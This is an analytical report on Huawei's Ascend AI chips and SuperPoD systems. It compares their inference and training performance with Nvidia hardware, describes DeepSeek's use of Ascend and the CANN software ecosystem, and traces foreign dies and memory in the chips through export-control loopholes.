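In June 2025, Zuo and colleagues published the first detailed performance results, from tests on 256 of the 384 chips. Six groups of 16 chips handled prefill, and the other 160 chips handled decode, with one expert on each of their 320 dies. Some of these dies held copies of busy experts or of an expert that every token uses. The cache was stored in the pooled memory of the general-purpose processors. An operator can shift chips between prefill and decode as users send longer prompts or ask for longer answers.

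The table gives tokens per second for each chip, with prompts of about 4,000 tokens. Efficiency is tokens per second divided by the chip's rated speed in trillions of 8-bit operations per second.

| Test | Ascend 910C | Nvidia H100 | Nvidia H800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill, default | 5,655 | 6,288 | – |
| Prefill, ideal balance | 6,688 | 7,417 | 7,839 |
| Decode | 1,943 | 2,172 | 2,325 |
| Efficiency, prefill (ideal balance) | 4.45 | 3.75 | 3.96 |
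| Efficiency, decode | 1.29 | 1.10 | 1.17 |

Huawei and SiliconFlow measured only the figures in the Ascend column. The H100 figures come from published tests of SGLang, a program for serving language models, and DeepSeek published the H800 figures. Nobody ran the same test on both Huawei's and Nvidia's machines.

The 910C handled about 90% as many tokens as the H100 in both stages, well above DeepSeek's estimate of about 60% of the H100's performance. Zuo and colleagues emphasise efficiency, where the 910C beats both Nvidia chips. But they measure efficiency as throughput relative to a chip's rated computing speed, which ignores electricity and cost. A lower rating raises the score, and the 910C's 8-bit rating is only about 76% of the H100's. Decode speed depends mainly on memory bandwidth, and the 910C has 96% of the H100's, so its decode result is roughly what you would expect from the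 data sheets.

The figure of 6,688 tokens per second in the paper's abstract is a projection that assumes every expert has exactly the same amount of work. The measured figure is 5,655. In decode, both the Ascend and H100 results assume that the model correctly guesses one extra token ahead 70% of the time. The H100s also ran larger batches, which raises their throughput, and took slightly longer per token.

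Software could easily matter more than any of this. Epoch AI cites SemiAnalysis tests in which changing the serving software raised the output of the same Nvidia GB300 rack from 1,920 to 9,228 tokens per second per chip. A 10% gap between different teams' results is therefore weak evidence of which hardware is better. The June results do show that expert engineers can get H100-class output from a 910C on a model that suits it.

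A chip's throughput depends on how quickly users need each token. At about 50 milliseconds per token, a chip can serve 96 requests at once, and each user gets about 20 tokens per second, which is faster than most people read. When Zuo and colleagues tightened the limit to 15 milliseconds, each chip could serve only eight requests at once, and its throughput fell from 1,943 to 538 tokens per second. Fast output matters for reasoning models, which may write thousands of tokens before they answer. The comparisons with Nvidia are all at about 50 milliseconds, so they don't show which system would be better at higher speeds.

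DeepSeek built R1 for 8-bit floating-point numbers, which the 910C cannot process, so engineers had to convert the model to use 8-bit integers to get these results. Nvidia's customers can skip this step. The 910C multiplies 8-bit integers about twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. But an 8-bit integer has only 256 evenly spaced values, so a few extreme numbers can force all the others to be rounded coarsely. The engineers rescaled the numbers to reduce this problem and kept the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. They did not have to retrain it.

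Across 16 benchmarks, the converted 8-bit model never scored more than 0.73 percentage points below DeepSeek's official service, and it sometimes scored higher. The 910C's lack of 8-bit floating point therefore matters less than its specifications suggest, at least for a company that can do the conversion. The chip reaches about 1.5 PFLOPS with 8-bit integers, compared with 1 PFLOPS for the newer Ascend 950 in 8-bit arithmetic.

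### Results from Huawei's cloud service

*Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (Xiao, He and colleagues, August 2025), by a second Huawei team, describes the company's commercial service. It reports 2,400 tokens per second per chip in decode, again at 50 milliseconds per token. The apparent 24% improvement since June comes mostly from using prompts half as long. With prompts of that length, the June team had already reached 2,360.

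The 2,400 figure comes from a test with uniform prompts and answers, although Xiao and colleagues describe it in their conclusion as a production result. Their actual production example used 128 chips. Users' prompts averaged 13,000 tokens, the first token arrived after 0.9 seconds, and later ones took 34.8 milliseconds each. Those are good response times for prompts that long. They report no throughput for this workload, but it was probably well below the June figure of 1,943, because longer prompts and faster responses both reduce throughput.

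The production example used a third of the machine, and the June decode test used well under half. Both used more chips than Nvidia's 72-chip domain has, so Huawei was getting some use out of its larger network. The evidence for using all 384 chips together is thinner. Xiao and colleagues ran one decode test on the full machine, with experts on some dies and the rest of the model on others, and got 2,400 tokens per second per chip, the same as on a smaller part of the machine.

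They also found problems that don't show up in short network tests. Collecting results from the experts took an average of 312 microseconds during a full run, about twice as long as in the June team's isolated test. Times ranged from 165 to 2,939 microseconds. Every die has to wait for the slowest one, so a brief delay anywhere holds up the whole group. Sending and collecting tokens took up about 36% of decode time, even on Huawei's fast network.

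In the first version of the service, one failed chip could force Huawei to restart an entire cluster. Later versions restart prefill and decode separately, or keep running with fewer chips in the decode group. If the network glitches, the chips go back one step and recompute the last token. Xiao and colleagues describe network instability and memory faults as frequent but don't publish failure rates, so it is hard to compare CloudMatrix384's reliability with that of Nvidia's systems.

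### CloudMatrix384 against the GB200 NVL72

In April 2025 Patel and colleagues compared CloudMatrix384 with Nvidia's best system at the time. They said Huawei was a generation behind in chips but arguably a generation ahead in scale-up systems. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* reproduces their figures, which are ratings and estimates rather than measurements.

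| | CloudMatrix384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| 16-bit compute (PFLOPS) | 300 | 180 | 1.7 |
| High-bandwidth memory (TB) | 49.2 | 13.8 | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 1,229 | 576 | 2.1 |
| Power (kW) | 559 | 145 | 3.9 |
| Power per trillion operations per second (W) | 1.87 | 0.81 | 2.3 |

A 910C does 0.78 PFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic, so 384 of them do 300. A Blackwell chip in the NVL72 does 2.5 PFLOPS, so 72 of them do 180. Huawei's system has 5.3 times as many chips, each 0.31 times as fast, which gives it 1.7 times the compute. In the current version of the SemiAnalysis article, Huawei's system uses 4.1 times as much power in total and 2.5 times as much per operation, slightly worse for Huawei than in the table.

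Comparing one system with one system is arbitrary, however, because CloudMatrix384 takes up 16 racks and the NVL72 takes up one. With the 559 kilowatts that CloudMatrix384 uses, a buyer could run almost four NVL72s and get more than twice the compute. Those racks would communicate much more slowly than CloudMatrix384's do, so Huawei's advantage is limited to work that needs more than 72 closely connected chips.

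Comparing the systems in 16-bit arithmetic also favors Huawei. The 910C's lowest-precision fast format is 8-bit, and CloudMatrix384 reaches about 577 PFLOPS in it. Blackwell chips also have a 4-bit mode, in which a rack of 72 B300s reaches 972 PFLOPS. A company that can serve its model in 4-bit numbers would get more compute from one Nvidia rack than from CloudMatrix384's 16 racks, although the Huawei system would still have more memory.

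### Can China afford the electricity?

Patel and colleagues argue that the extra power use hardly matters in China because, they say, the country is short of chips, not electricity. Since 2011, China has added generating capacity equal to that of the entire US grid. Tom's Hardware reports that electricity prices in some Chinese regions had fallen to $56 per megawatt-hour by 2025, compared with a national average of about $91 in 2022.

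A rough calculation supports them. Nvidia hardware with the same 16-bit compute as CloudMatrix384 would draw about 242 kilowatts, so Huawei's system needs 317 kilowatts more. At $56 per megawatt-hour, that extra power costs about $155,000 a year, or $250,000 at the older price. If a 910C costs about $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes for the Ascend 950DT, the chips alone cost $7.7 million. The extra electricity therefore adds 2% to 3% of the chips' price each year, not counting cooling. That is a nuisance, but it wouldn't stop a Chinese company that can't legally buy the Nvidia system. It would be a stronger reason to avoid Ascend in countries where electricity costs more and Nvidia's chips are available.

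CloudMatrix384's heavy use of silicon and memory is a more serious problem than its power use, because China has plenty of electricity but export controls have made advanced dies and memory scarce. The system contains 768 large logic dies, while Nvidia would need about 240 for the same 16-bit compute. It also uses over twice as much high-bandwidth memory per operation as Nvidia's hardware. Joining chips into larger systems can make each chip more useful, but it doesn't increase the number Huawei can produce, and every large system leaves fewer chips for other customers.

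### Why the Atlas 950 is a different kind of machine

Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, was supposed to connect up to 8,192 Ascend 950DTs in 160 cabinets. Xu said it would deliver 8,000 PFLOPS in 8-bit arithmetic and that its internal network would carry 16 petabytes per second. It would have up to about 21 times as many chips as the CloudMatrix384, and its network works differently.

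CloudMatrix384's second-layer switch chips have 48 ports each, and its 48 servers already use all of them. Epoch AI writes that Huawei cannot keep the network non-blocking at 8,192 Ascend chips and has to arrange it as a hierarchy. Each rack joins 64 chips, 16 racks make a group of 1,024, and another layer of switches joins eight groups. Neighbouring chips have short, fast connections, but data for a distant chip passes through several shared links, any of which may be congested.

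This changes what the advertised bandwidth means. Huawei's total of 16 petabytes per second is 2 terabytes per second per chip, or 1 terabyte per second in each direction. In an NVL72, every chip can send 0.9 terabytes per second to the rest of the rack, even when all the others are sending too. In the Atlas 950, 1 terabyte per second is only the rate at which a chip can put data into the network. Suppose, for illustration, that the links between the 1,024-chip groups can carry a quarter of what the chips put in. If every chip sent data to another group at once, each would get 0.25 terabytes per second.

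Huawei has not published the bisection bandwidth (how much data can cross the network when half the chips send to the other half) or the bandwidth between any two given chips. Without these figures, outsiders cannot say how large the problem is.

A congested hierarchy could still be useful. Bandwidth per chip falls from 0.9 to 0.1 terabytes per second when data leaves an NVL72, so even the illustrative 0.25 would be faster than Nvidia's links between racks. Mixture-of-experts models may also lose less performance than other workloads, because they send many small messages. In the June tests, each token sent to an expert took up only 7.5 kilobytes. Epoch AI thinks good software could keep most of the heavy traffic local and make the system competitive, but it also concludes there is too little evidence from real workloads to assume that large systems make up for the weakness of Huawei's chips.

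### What has shipped

Huawei says customers are already using the Atlas 950, but the version it has shown and put on sale as a cloud service is much smaller than the one it announced. In September 2025, Huawei said its cloud system would grow from 384 chips to 8,192 (Huawei, 2025), and it was still advertising a machine of up to that size at the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona in early 2026. Huawei first showed an Atlas 950 publicly in July 2026, as *Huawei to unveil largest Ascend SuperPoD at Xi-opened WAIC* (Li, 2026) had reported it would. The machine on show had 16 compute racks and 1,024 chips, with optional expansion to 8,192, according to *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号* (陶, 2026).

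TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) describes a cloud service built on a 1,024-chip cluster, with launches planned for 30 September in China and 30 November elsewhere. The full design has 8,192 chips in eight groups of that size. The service uses only one group, so it avoids the top layer of the network, where congestion is likely to be worst. There is no public sign so far of a working machine of the full size.

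With 1,024 chips, the Atlas 950 delivers about 2,000 PFLOPS in 4-bit arithmetic, less than a single NVL72 rack of Nvidia's new Rubin chips, which is rated at 2,520. It would still have about 2.6 times the rack's memory bandwidth if all its chips were 950DTs. But the 950DT was not due until the fourth quarter of 2026, and Huawei said in mid-September that Atlas 950s were already in commercial use. Those machines must have contained either early 950DTs or the 950PR, which has less than half the bandwidth.

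CloudMatrix384's hardware has the better commercial record. In September 2025, Xu put the number of 384-chip systems at more than 300, and a year later Huawei put it at more than 1,000, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026).

Huawei has since announced the Atlas 960. ABC News' *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026) reports that the announcement, so soon after the Atlas 950, surprised some analysts. The system has not shipped, and Huawei does not plan to release the first Ascend 960 chips until the first quarter of 2027. The 2025 plan was for 15,488 chips, but the version that Huawei (2026) presented in September, the Atlas 960E, has up to 4,096, with the same total compute as the full Atlas 950. It replaces 48,000 conventional optical modules with 5,500 new ones mounted close to the chips. Huawei says this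 saves more than 550 kilowatts, about as much power as a whole CloudMatrix384 uses, and doubles the time the system runs without a fault. If these gains hold up in use, they would ease two of the main drawbacks of optical networks, high power use and frequent faults.

No independent measurements of the Atlas 950 or 960 appear to exist. Huawei's performance figures for the Atlas 950 date from September 2025, before the machine was available. Xu projected that it would have 17 times the training performance and 26.5 times the inference performance of the 384-chip system, with 21.3 times as many chips. By that projection, each new chip would be only about 24% faster than a 910C at inference, with the help of 4-bit arithmetic, and about 20% slower at training.

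## What Chinese AI labs report from using Ascend

By late 2026, Chinese companies were running large AI models on Ascend, and DeepSeek was serving customers on the new Ascend 950DT. There is much less evidence that anyone can train a leading model on Ascend from scratch. Most of that evidence comes from Huawei, and the best-known attempt by another company reportedly failed.

These individual cases are not a fair sample. A lab that gets its model working on Chinese chips has commercial and political reasons to announce it, so successes come with papers and numbers. A lab that gives up usually keeps quiet, so the public hears about failures from anonymous sources, if at all, and with few details. Technical papers and published code deserve the most weight because other engineers can check them, and company statements deserve less. Anonymous press reports are the hardest to check, but they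 are often the only accounts of a failure.

### Why training is harder than running a model

Inference, which means running a finished model, splits into many small jobs. Each group of chips holds a copy of the model and answers requests. If a chip fails, the operator loses a few answers and sends new requests to another group.

In training, thousands of chips work on the same model for weeks. At each step they process some text, calculate how every parameter should change, and add up their results before any of them can go on. A single failed chip can therefore stop the whole run, and the operator has to restart from the last saved copy. If each chip failed once in five years on average (a made-up figure), a group of eight would have a failure about every seven and a half months, but a cluster of 6,000 would have one about every seven hours.

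Training also needs more software, because engineers have to write efficient code for calculating parameter changes as well as for producing answers. Rounding errors that would barely affect one answer can build up over a long training run. The chips have to exchange far more data during training, too. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's NVLink connections are over ten times as fast as PCIe 4.0, the ordinary standard used with the 910C, which is why Huawei developed UnifiedBus.

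### DeepSeek's failed attempt in 2025

DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on Nvidia chips. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Chinese officials encouraged it to use Ascend instead, according to three people who spoke to the Financial Times. insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025) quotes the newspaper as saying that DeepSeek then ran into "persistent technical issues" while training its next model, R2. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues* reports that Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful run even with them on site. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training, kept Ascend for inference, and delayed the model.

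Tom's Hardware lists the reported causes of DeepSeek's failure to train on Ascend as unstable performance, slow connections between chips and gaps in Huawei's CANN software. Training depends most on stable performance, fast connections and complete software. The many articles about the failure all go back to one Financial Times report, so they count as one piece of evidence. They don't say how many chips DeepSeek used or how far any run got.

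东方财富网's *国芯训练国模！DeepSeek下一代大模型计划用昇腾芯片训练* (2026), citing several people in the supply chain, says that DeepSeek had until then used Ascend mainly for inference, starting with a large deployment around the Chinese New Year of 2025. This is what one would expect if the attempt to train R2 on Ascend had failed.

### The 60% estimate

DeepSeek researchers estimated that the 910C reaches about 60% of the H100's performance in inference, according to technology press reports of their tests in February 2025. The figure is often cited as a general verdict on the chip. The reports did not give the model, the number of simultaneous requests or the software version, so nobody can repeat the test. They did say that hand-tuned code could raise the figure.

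That seems to have happened. Four months later, Huawei and SiliconFlow published results from CloudMatrix384 that reached about 90% of the H100's output. The 60% figure is probably a fair estimate of what skilled outsiders could get from a 910C with early 2025 software, but it is a poor measure of what the hardware can do and doesn't cover training performance.

### Models trained on Ascend

Huawei has published the most detailed accounts of training on Ascend, based on its own Pangu models. The usual measure of efficiency is model FLOPs utilisation, the useful arithmetic a system does as a share of its rated maximum. Time spent waiting for data keeps utilisation well below 100% on any system. Meta reported 38% to 43% for its largest Llama 3 model, which it trained on H100s.

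*Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes a dense model with 135 billion parameters that Huawei trained on 8,192 Ascend chips at about 50% utilisation. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, which keeps the arithmetic regular and the communication between chips predictable. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so Pangu Ultra's 13.2 trillion tokens required about 10²⁵ operations. If the chips were 910Bs, this would have taken around eleven weeks of continuous work, long enough to test reliability.

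*Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports 30.0% utilisation when training a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 chips. Lower utilisation is normal for this design because of the heavy data traffic between experts. Huawei says the model performs about as well as DeepSeek-R1.

The two Pangu papers came out in April and May 2025, within months of DeepSeek's reported failure. Both accounts can be true. Huawei could choose a model to suit its chips, and the MoE team used simulations to pick a design that would run well on Ascend, whereas DeepSeek had its own designs and years of code written for Nvidia. The papers show that Huawei's engineers can train a large model on Ascend, but not that customers can train their own models on it, which matters more for sales.

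Other Chinese companies have made similar claims in less detail. iFlytek said it trained its Spark X1 reasoning model entirely on Chinese hardware, and in January 2026 Zhipu said the same of its image generator, GLM-Image, which it trained on Ascend. Both companies are on the US Entity List, so they have little choice of supplier. Their models show that a determined lab can train on Ascend, but not that a lab able to buy Nvidia chips would prefer it.

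### What DeepSeek V4 used Ascend for

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026 in two versions, a large one called Pro and a cheaper one called Flash. Press accounts disagree about the hardware used to train it. Fortune (2026) wrote that DeepSeek said it had used Ascend to train the model. Baptista, reporting for Reuters, wrote that Huawei said its chips were used for part of V4-Flash's training, and that DeepSeek did not say what hardware it had used.

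DeepSeek probably did most of the training for its V4 model on Nvidia chips. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model's technical report, explains how DeepSeek made training reproducible by describing code for "SMs", the processing units of an Nvidia chip. The report also says DeepSeek tested its method for running the model's expert sub-networks on both Nvidia and Ascend chips, but the speed it gives for that method is for inference work.

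| Task | Role of Ascend | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Training V4-Flash | Part of the work, amount unknown | Huawei's statement |
| Training V4-Pro | Not established | Conflicting press accounts |
| Serving V4 from release day | Part of DeepSeek's own service | Outside analysts |
| Further training of V4-Pro by another lab | The whole job | Technical paper |
| Serving V4.1 Flash, December 2026 | Substantial customer traffic | DeepSeek's statement and code |

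Ascend was important for serving V4. Chow and Chen report in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model* that Huawei had adapted its whole line of large Ascend systems to run V4 inference before the release. DeepSeek warned that it could serve only a limited amount of traffic until Ascend 950 systems shipped in quantity later in the year. Baptista adds that DeepSeek charged up to 12 times as much for Pro as for Flash because it was short of high-end computing power, and that it expected to cut the price when those systems arrived.

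The best evidence on training came from a different lab. In June 2026 a Huawei-led team said it had further trained V4-Pro on 1,000 910Cs. Tom's Hardware was sceptical because the announcement gave no benchmarks, running time or efficiency figure. In July, *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) gave some of these details. It describes how researchers at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute trained the finished model, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, to turn business problems such as scheduling and transport into mathematics that a computer can solve. The training could change all the parameters, so the chips had to do every kind of calculation that training from scratch requires. V4-Pro's average score on four tests of this skill rose from 70.2% to 77.3%.

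The system reached only 11.67% of its rated speed with the open-source training recipe. After the engineers reorganised the work and rewrote key parts of the code, it reached 34.22%, which is respectable for a model of this kind. Further training is much shorter than training from scratch, so the paper is better evidence of the system's speed than of its reliability over months.

By December DeepSeek had much stronger evidence for inference. In October it had released DeepInfer, the software that runs its commercial service, with support for both Nvidia and Huawei chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026). On 1 December it published the version it uses to serve V4.1 Flash on Ascend, and figures from two hours of live traffic. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026)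 reports that prompts averaged about 98,000 tokens, half of all answers began within 277 milliseconds, and each user then received about 138 tokens per second. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾平台生产级推理代码DeepInfer 已承接V4.1 Flash流量* (2026) identifies the machines as 950DTs.

Those are excellent speeds, but most of each prompt was already cached, so the chips had little to process before answering. The speed for one user also doesn't show how many users each chip served. DeepSeek's revenue gives some indication of that. 钛媒体's *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* puts it at 118 yuan, or about $17, per card per hour at off-peak prices. If a 950DT costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, seven weeks at that rate would pay for the chip, before electricity and other costs. But the figure covers two hours that DeepSeek chose, which may not be typical. Still, DeepSeek is taking a bigger risk by serving paying customers on Ascend than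 it would by only issuing a press release, and other engineers can now run the code themselves.

### CANN and the cost of leaving CUDA

Most AI researchers never write code for a particular chip. They describe a model in a general tool such as PyTorch, which runs small programs called kernels to do each calculation on the chip. Nvidia's CUDA comes with a huge number of fast, well-tested kernels. Huawei's counterpart, CANN, first released in 2018, has fewer. A standard model may move to Ascend with little trouble, but a lab with an unusual design has to find, fix or write the kernels it needs.

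In the Shenzhen results, untuned code ran about a third as fast as tuned code on the same chips, so a lab that skipped the tuning would need nearly three times as many 910Cs to finish in the same time. That is a serious disadvantage when chips are scarce, especially for labs with few specialists.

Part of the difficulty is the hardware. Earlier Ascend chips use SIMD (single instruction, multiple data), in which one instruction handles a whole row of numbers. This uses silicon efficiently, but the programmer has to arrange the numbers in neat blocks and plan their movement through the chip. CUDA uses SIMT (single instruction, multiple threads), in which the programmer writes what to do with one item and the chip runs thousands of copies, each of which can fetch its data from a different place.

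To handle long texts with less computation, V4 looks back only at selected parts of the text, and the selection changes with every token. *SLAI T-Rex* found that the 910C's matrix units were over 90% busy during ordinary matrix multiplication. During this selective lookup, the chip's vector units did arithmetic only about 9.5% of the time and otherwise waited for the chip to gather scattered data. The lookups took up about a quarter of all computing time, more than the matrix multiplications.

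Epoch AI notes that the Ascend 950 supports SIMT as well as SIMD, which takes some extra chip area. SIMT should make irregular code easier to write and CUDA code easier to adapt. But it doesn't let CUDA programs run unchanged, and the fastest kernels will still need tuning for Ascend.

That tuning may have to allow for several versions of the chip. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) reports that the 950 comes in many variants with different numbers of working cores, because only some dies meet the full specification. In one test on a 950PR with 56 vector cores, a small task took 182 nanoseconds when split into 56 pieces and 391 when split into 64, because the extra pieces had to wait for a second round. Code tuned for one variant could therefore run much more slowly on another.

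To get outsiders to share the work, Huawei began open-sourcing CANN in August 2025, which lets developers read and change its lower layers instead of waiting for Huawei to fix a problem. It has also connected Ascend to the standard open-source tools. One of them, vLLM, now has a tutorial for running a compressed version of V4-Flash on a single eight-chip Ascend server (vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Flash*). Companies can avoid most of the work of moving to Ascend if they only want to run a popular open model, but not if they want to invent new ones.

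### Is forced use improving the software?

Critics of the export controls worry about a feedback loop. Labs that cannot get enough Nvidia chips move work to Ascend, where they fix some of the faults they find and report others to Huawei. Huawei then improves its CANN software and designs its next chip around what the labs need. The better software makes Ascend attractive to labs that had avoided it. Nvidia built much of its lead this way, with leading American labs as its testers. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in April 2026 that DeepSeek launching on Huawei first would be "a horrible outcome for our nation", as BNN Bloomberg's *DeepSeek previews new AI model adapted to run on Huawei chips* (2026) reports.

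There is good evidence that the loop has started. When DeepSeek released V3 and R1, only CUDA could run them properly on the first day. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports that with V4, CANN could too. AMD's software at first generated only one or two tokens per second for each user, though AMD made it over 100 times faster within a month. Shan and colleagues count only CUDA and CANN as ready at launch, but TrendForce reports that other Chinese chips, including Cambricon's, also supported V4 at that point.

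Reuters reported in February 2026 that DeepSeek had given Huawei, but not American chipmakers, early access to V4. The model still ran on CUDA on the first day, partly because DeepSeek's own engineers write CUDA code. V4's launch therefore shows that CANN can support a new model promptly when the lab cooperates, and that CUDA can do so without Nvidia's involvement.

The gap between Ascend and Nvidia is narrowing in the code DeepSeek publishes. In April it released only a CUDA version of the kernel that runs V4's experts, although it had also tested the method on Ascend. On 30 September it released Ascend support for six of its programming tools and kernel libraries, including the library that contains that kernel. Other labs can now use Ascend work that previously only DeepSeek had.

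Labs can also influence the hardware. *DeepSeek-V4* advises chip designers that, for V4-Pro's experts, each gigabyte per second of network bandwidth is enough for about 6.1 trillion operations per second, and that more bandwidth brings little benefit. By that rule, an Ascend 950 needs at most about 330 gigabytes per second, a third of the 1 terabyte per second that Huawei gives it. Other work may need more, and chips far apart in a large Huawei system may communicate at less than the full rate. But Huawei could use advice like this to decide where to save silicon.

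Analysts disagree about how far the loop has progressed. Shan and Patel call the Huawei ecosystem "already mature". Epoch AI calls the loop "still nascent", says CANN is years behind CUDA, and notes that Chinese labs still choose Nvidia when they can get it. They may disagree partly because Shan and Patel examined DeepSeek's code for DeepSeek's own models, which some of China's best engineers have tuned. A lab with a different model design would benefit less from that code. Shan and Patel are probably right about serving DeepSeek's models, and Epoch AI is probably right about most other work, especially training.

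DeepSeek reportedly plans to try again, training its next major model, V5, on Ascend. A Chinese financial newspaper reported the plan on 3 November, citing several industry sources (TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026)). The main training chip would reportedly be the Ascend 950 (Li's *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (2026)). The sources are anonymous, and the plan could fail, as the R2 attempt reportedly did. If DeepSeek does complete V5 on Ascend, that will be better evidence than the Pangu papers, because an outside lab will have trained a model of its own design on Ascend after reportedly failing to do so two years earlier.

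## Teardowns and supply tracing: who made the dies and the memory

Most published Ascend performance results come from the 910C, and the 910C samples that outside engineers have opened contained logic dies from Taiwan and memory from South Korea. Nobody seems to have published a teardown of its successor, the Ascend 950, so the origin of that chip's parts is still partly guesswork.

### What a teardown can show

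In a teardown, engineers open the package, photograph the dies, and cut through them to measure the transistors and wires. Every foundry's process has distinctive structures and dimensions, so these measurements can identify the maker even if the package carries no name. TechInsights, a Canadian analysis firm, used this method in *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) to show that SMIC had made the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone chip, on its N+3 process.

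Date codes can also show that a chip came from old stock. 3DTested reports that TechInsights traced the Kirin 9006C, an advanced Huawei laptop chip, to TSMC and dated its packaging to the last week of August 2020, about two weeks before TSMC had to stop supplying Huawei. Some observers had thought the chip was a Chinese breakthrough made by SMIC.

Photographs of a die's layout are weaker evidence of who made it. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* includes images from a hobbyist, Kurnalsalts, showing that the Ascend 910B has fewer cores than the original 910. The hobbyist's captions suggest that SMIC made the 910B, but the images don't prove it. Kurnalsalts later took apart a Huawei server processor, and TrendForce's *Huawei’s 5nm Kunpeng 930 Leak Raises Big Question* (2025) leaves open whether TSMC or SMIC made its main dies.

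Even a perfect teardown covers only the chips examined. If half of all 910Cs contained SMIC dies and the other half TSMC dies, three chips picked at random would all contain TSMC dies one time in eight, and chips from the same batch are not a random sample. A teardown also can't show who sold a part to Huawei or whether the sale was legal.

### Inside the 910C

TechInsights (2025) announced on 25 August that it had finished its first analyses of a 910C but kept the results for subscribers. They became public on 3 October. According to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025), TechInsights had examined multiple samples and concluded that TSMC made the logic dies. The memory was HBM2E, an older generation of high-bandwidth memory. A longer copy of the article, reposted as *华为昇腾910C芯片被曝使用台积电、三星和SK海力士的先进组件*, adds that one sample contained Samsung's memory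 and another contained SK Hynix's.

Bloomberg wrote that "at least some" Ascend chips contained these parts. The samples show that Huawei used foreign dies and memory, but not what share of 910Cs contained them. Both Korean companies say they stopped selling to Huawei after the 2020 controls, according to Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*. That could be true, since Huawei could have got the memory from other buyers.

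### The Sophgo orders

After September 2020, TSMC could not legally make advanced chips for Huawei, but it could still make them for most other Chinese companies. One of these, the chip designer Sophgo, ordered dies on TSMC's 7-nanometre process that ended up with Huawei. Epoch AI puts the purchases at roughly $500 million in 2024. It calls Sophgo a shell company, although Sophgo did design chips of its own and has denied doing business with Huawei. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a SemiAnalysis report, estimates that Huawei received more than 2.9 million Ascend dies.

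If those figures cover the same orders, TSMC charged about $170 per die, or $345 for the pair in a 910C. That is a small fraction of the roughly $20,000 an Ascend may sell for, so Huawei could afford to pay an intermediary very well. According to TrendForce, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, warned that other approved companies might be tempted to place orders for Huawei in the same way.

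In October 2024 a TechInsights teardown exposed the scheme by finding a TSMC die in an Ascend 910B. TSMC alerted the US government and stopped shipping to Sophgo. The following month, the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop supplying Chinese customers with advanced AI chips. In January 2025 the department put Sophgo on the Entity List and required foundries to presume that an advanced chip fell under the controls unless an approved designer or packaging company vouched for it. In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more.

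By then the dies were already in China. CSIS's sources put the number at a little over 2 million, lower than Patel and colleagues' figure, and said Huawei had all of them. The difference affects how many dies SMIC must have supplied. Patel and colleagues count 507,000 Ascends shipped in 2024, mostly 910Bs with one logic die each, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 two-die 910Cs. Those chips contain 2.0 to 2.2 million logic dies. If a fifth of packages failed, as Epoch AI assumes, Huawei would have needed 2.5 to 2.8 million.

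A stock of 2.9 million dies could therefore have supplied every Ascend that Huawei shipped in both years. That fits McGuire's suspicion that SMIC made few or none of the earlier dies, but doesn't prove it. Patel and colleagues believe SMIC did make some. If the stock was close to 2 million, SMIC must have made several hundred thousand dies.

Sophgo may not have been the only leak. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei has also used shell companies to get TSMC to make its server processors and the switch chips that link Ascends together. Their evidence for the processors includes the Kunpeng 930, whose maker is disputed. Even if TSMC made it, investigators would need a manufacturing date to tell a new violation from old stock, because TSMC dies can sit in a warehouse for years, as the Kirin 9006C's did.

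### The memory stockpile

Most of Huawei's foreign memory came from stock bought before US export controls took full effect. The United States announced its controls on high-bandwidth memory on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance from 31 December. Officials and the press had already been discussing the restrictions for months. Samsung had struggled to sell its memory to Western makers of AI chips, so it had plenty to offer. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung supplied China with 11.4 million stacks, 7 million of them in the month between announcement and enforcement. Other suppliers and routes brought the total to about 13 million. Chinese customers then passed the memory on to Huawei.

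A 910C has 128 gigabytes of memory and each stack holds 16, so each chip needs eight stacks. Thirteen million stacks are enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs, the figure Patel and colleagues give. That is an upper limit, because other Chinese companies took some of the memory and some packages fail. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of the stacks and that 80% of packages work, which lowers the figure to about 1.04 million. The table applies the same packaging loss to the dies.

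| Foreign stock | Quantity | 910Cs with no losses | 910Cs if 80% of packages work |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC dies, CSIS's sources | over 2 million | 1 million | 0.8 million |
| TSMC dies, Patel and colleagues | 2.9 million | 1.45 million | 1.16 million |
| Memory stacks, all Chinese companies | 13 million | 1.6 million | 1.3 million |
| Memory stacks, Huawei's assumed share | 10.4 million | 1.3 million | 1.04 million |

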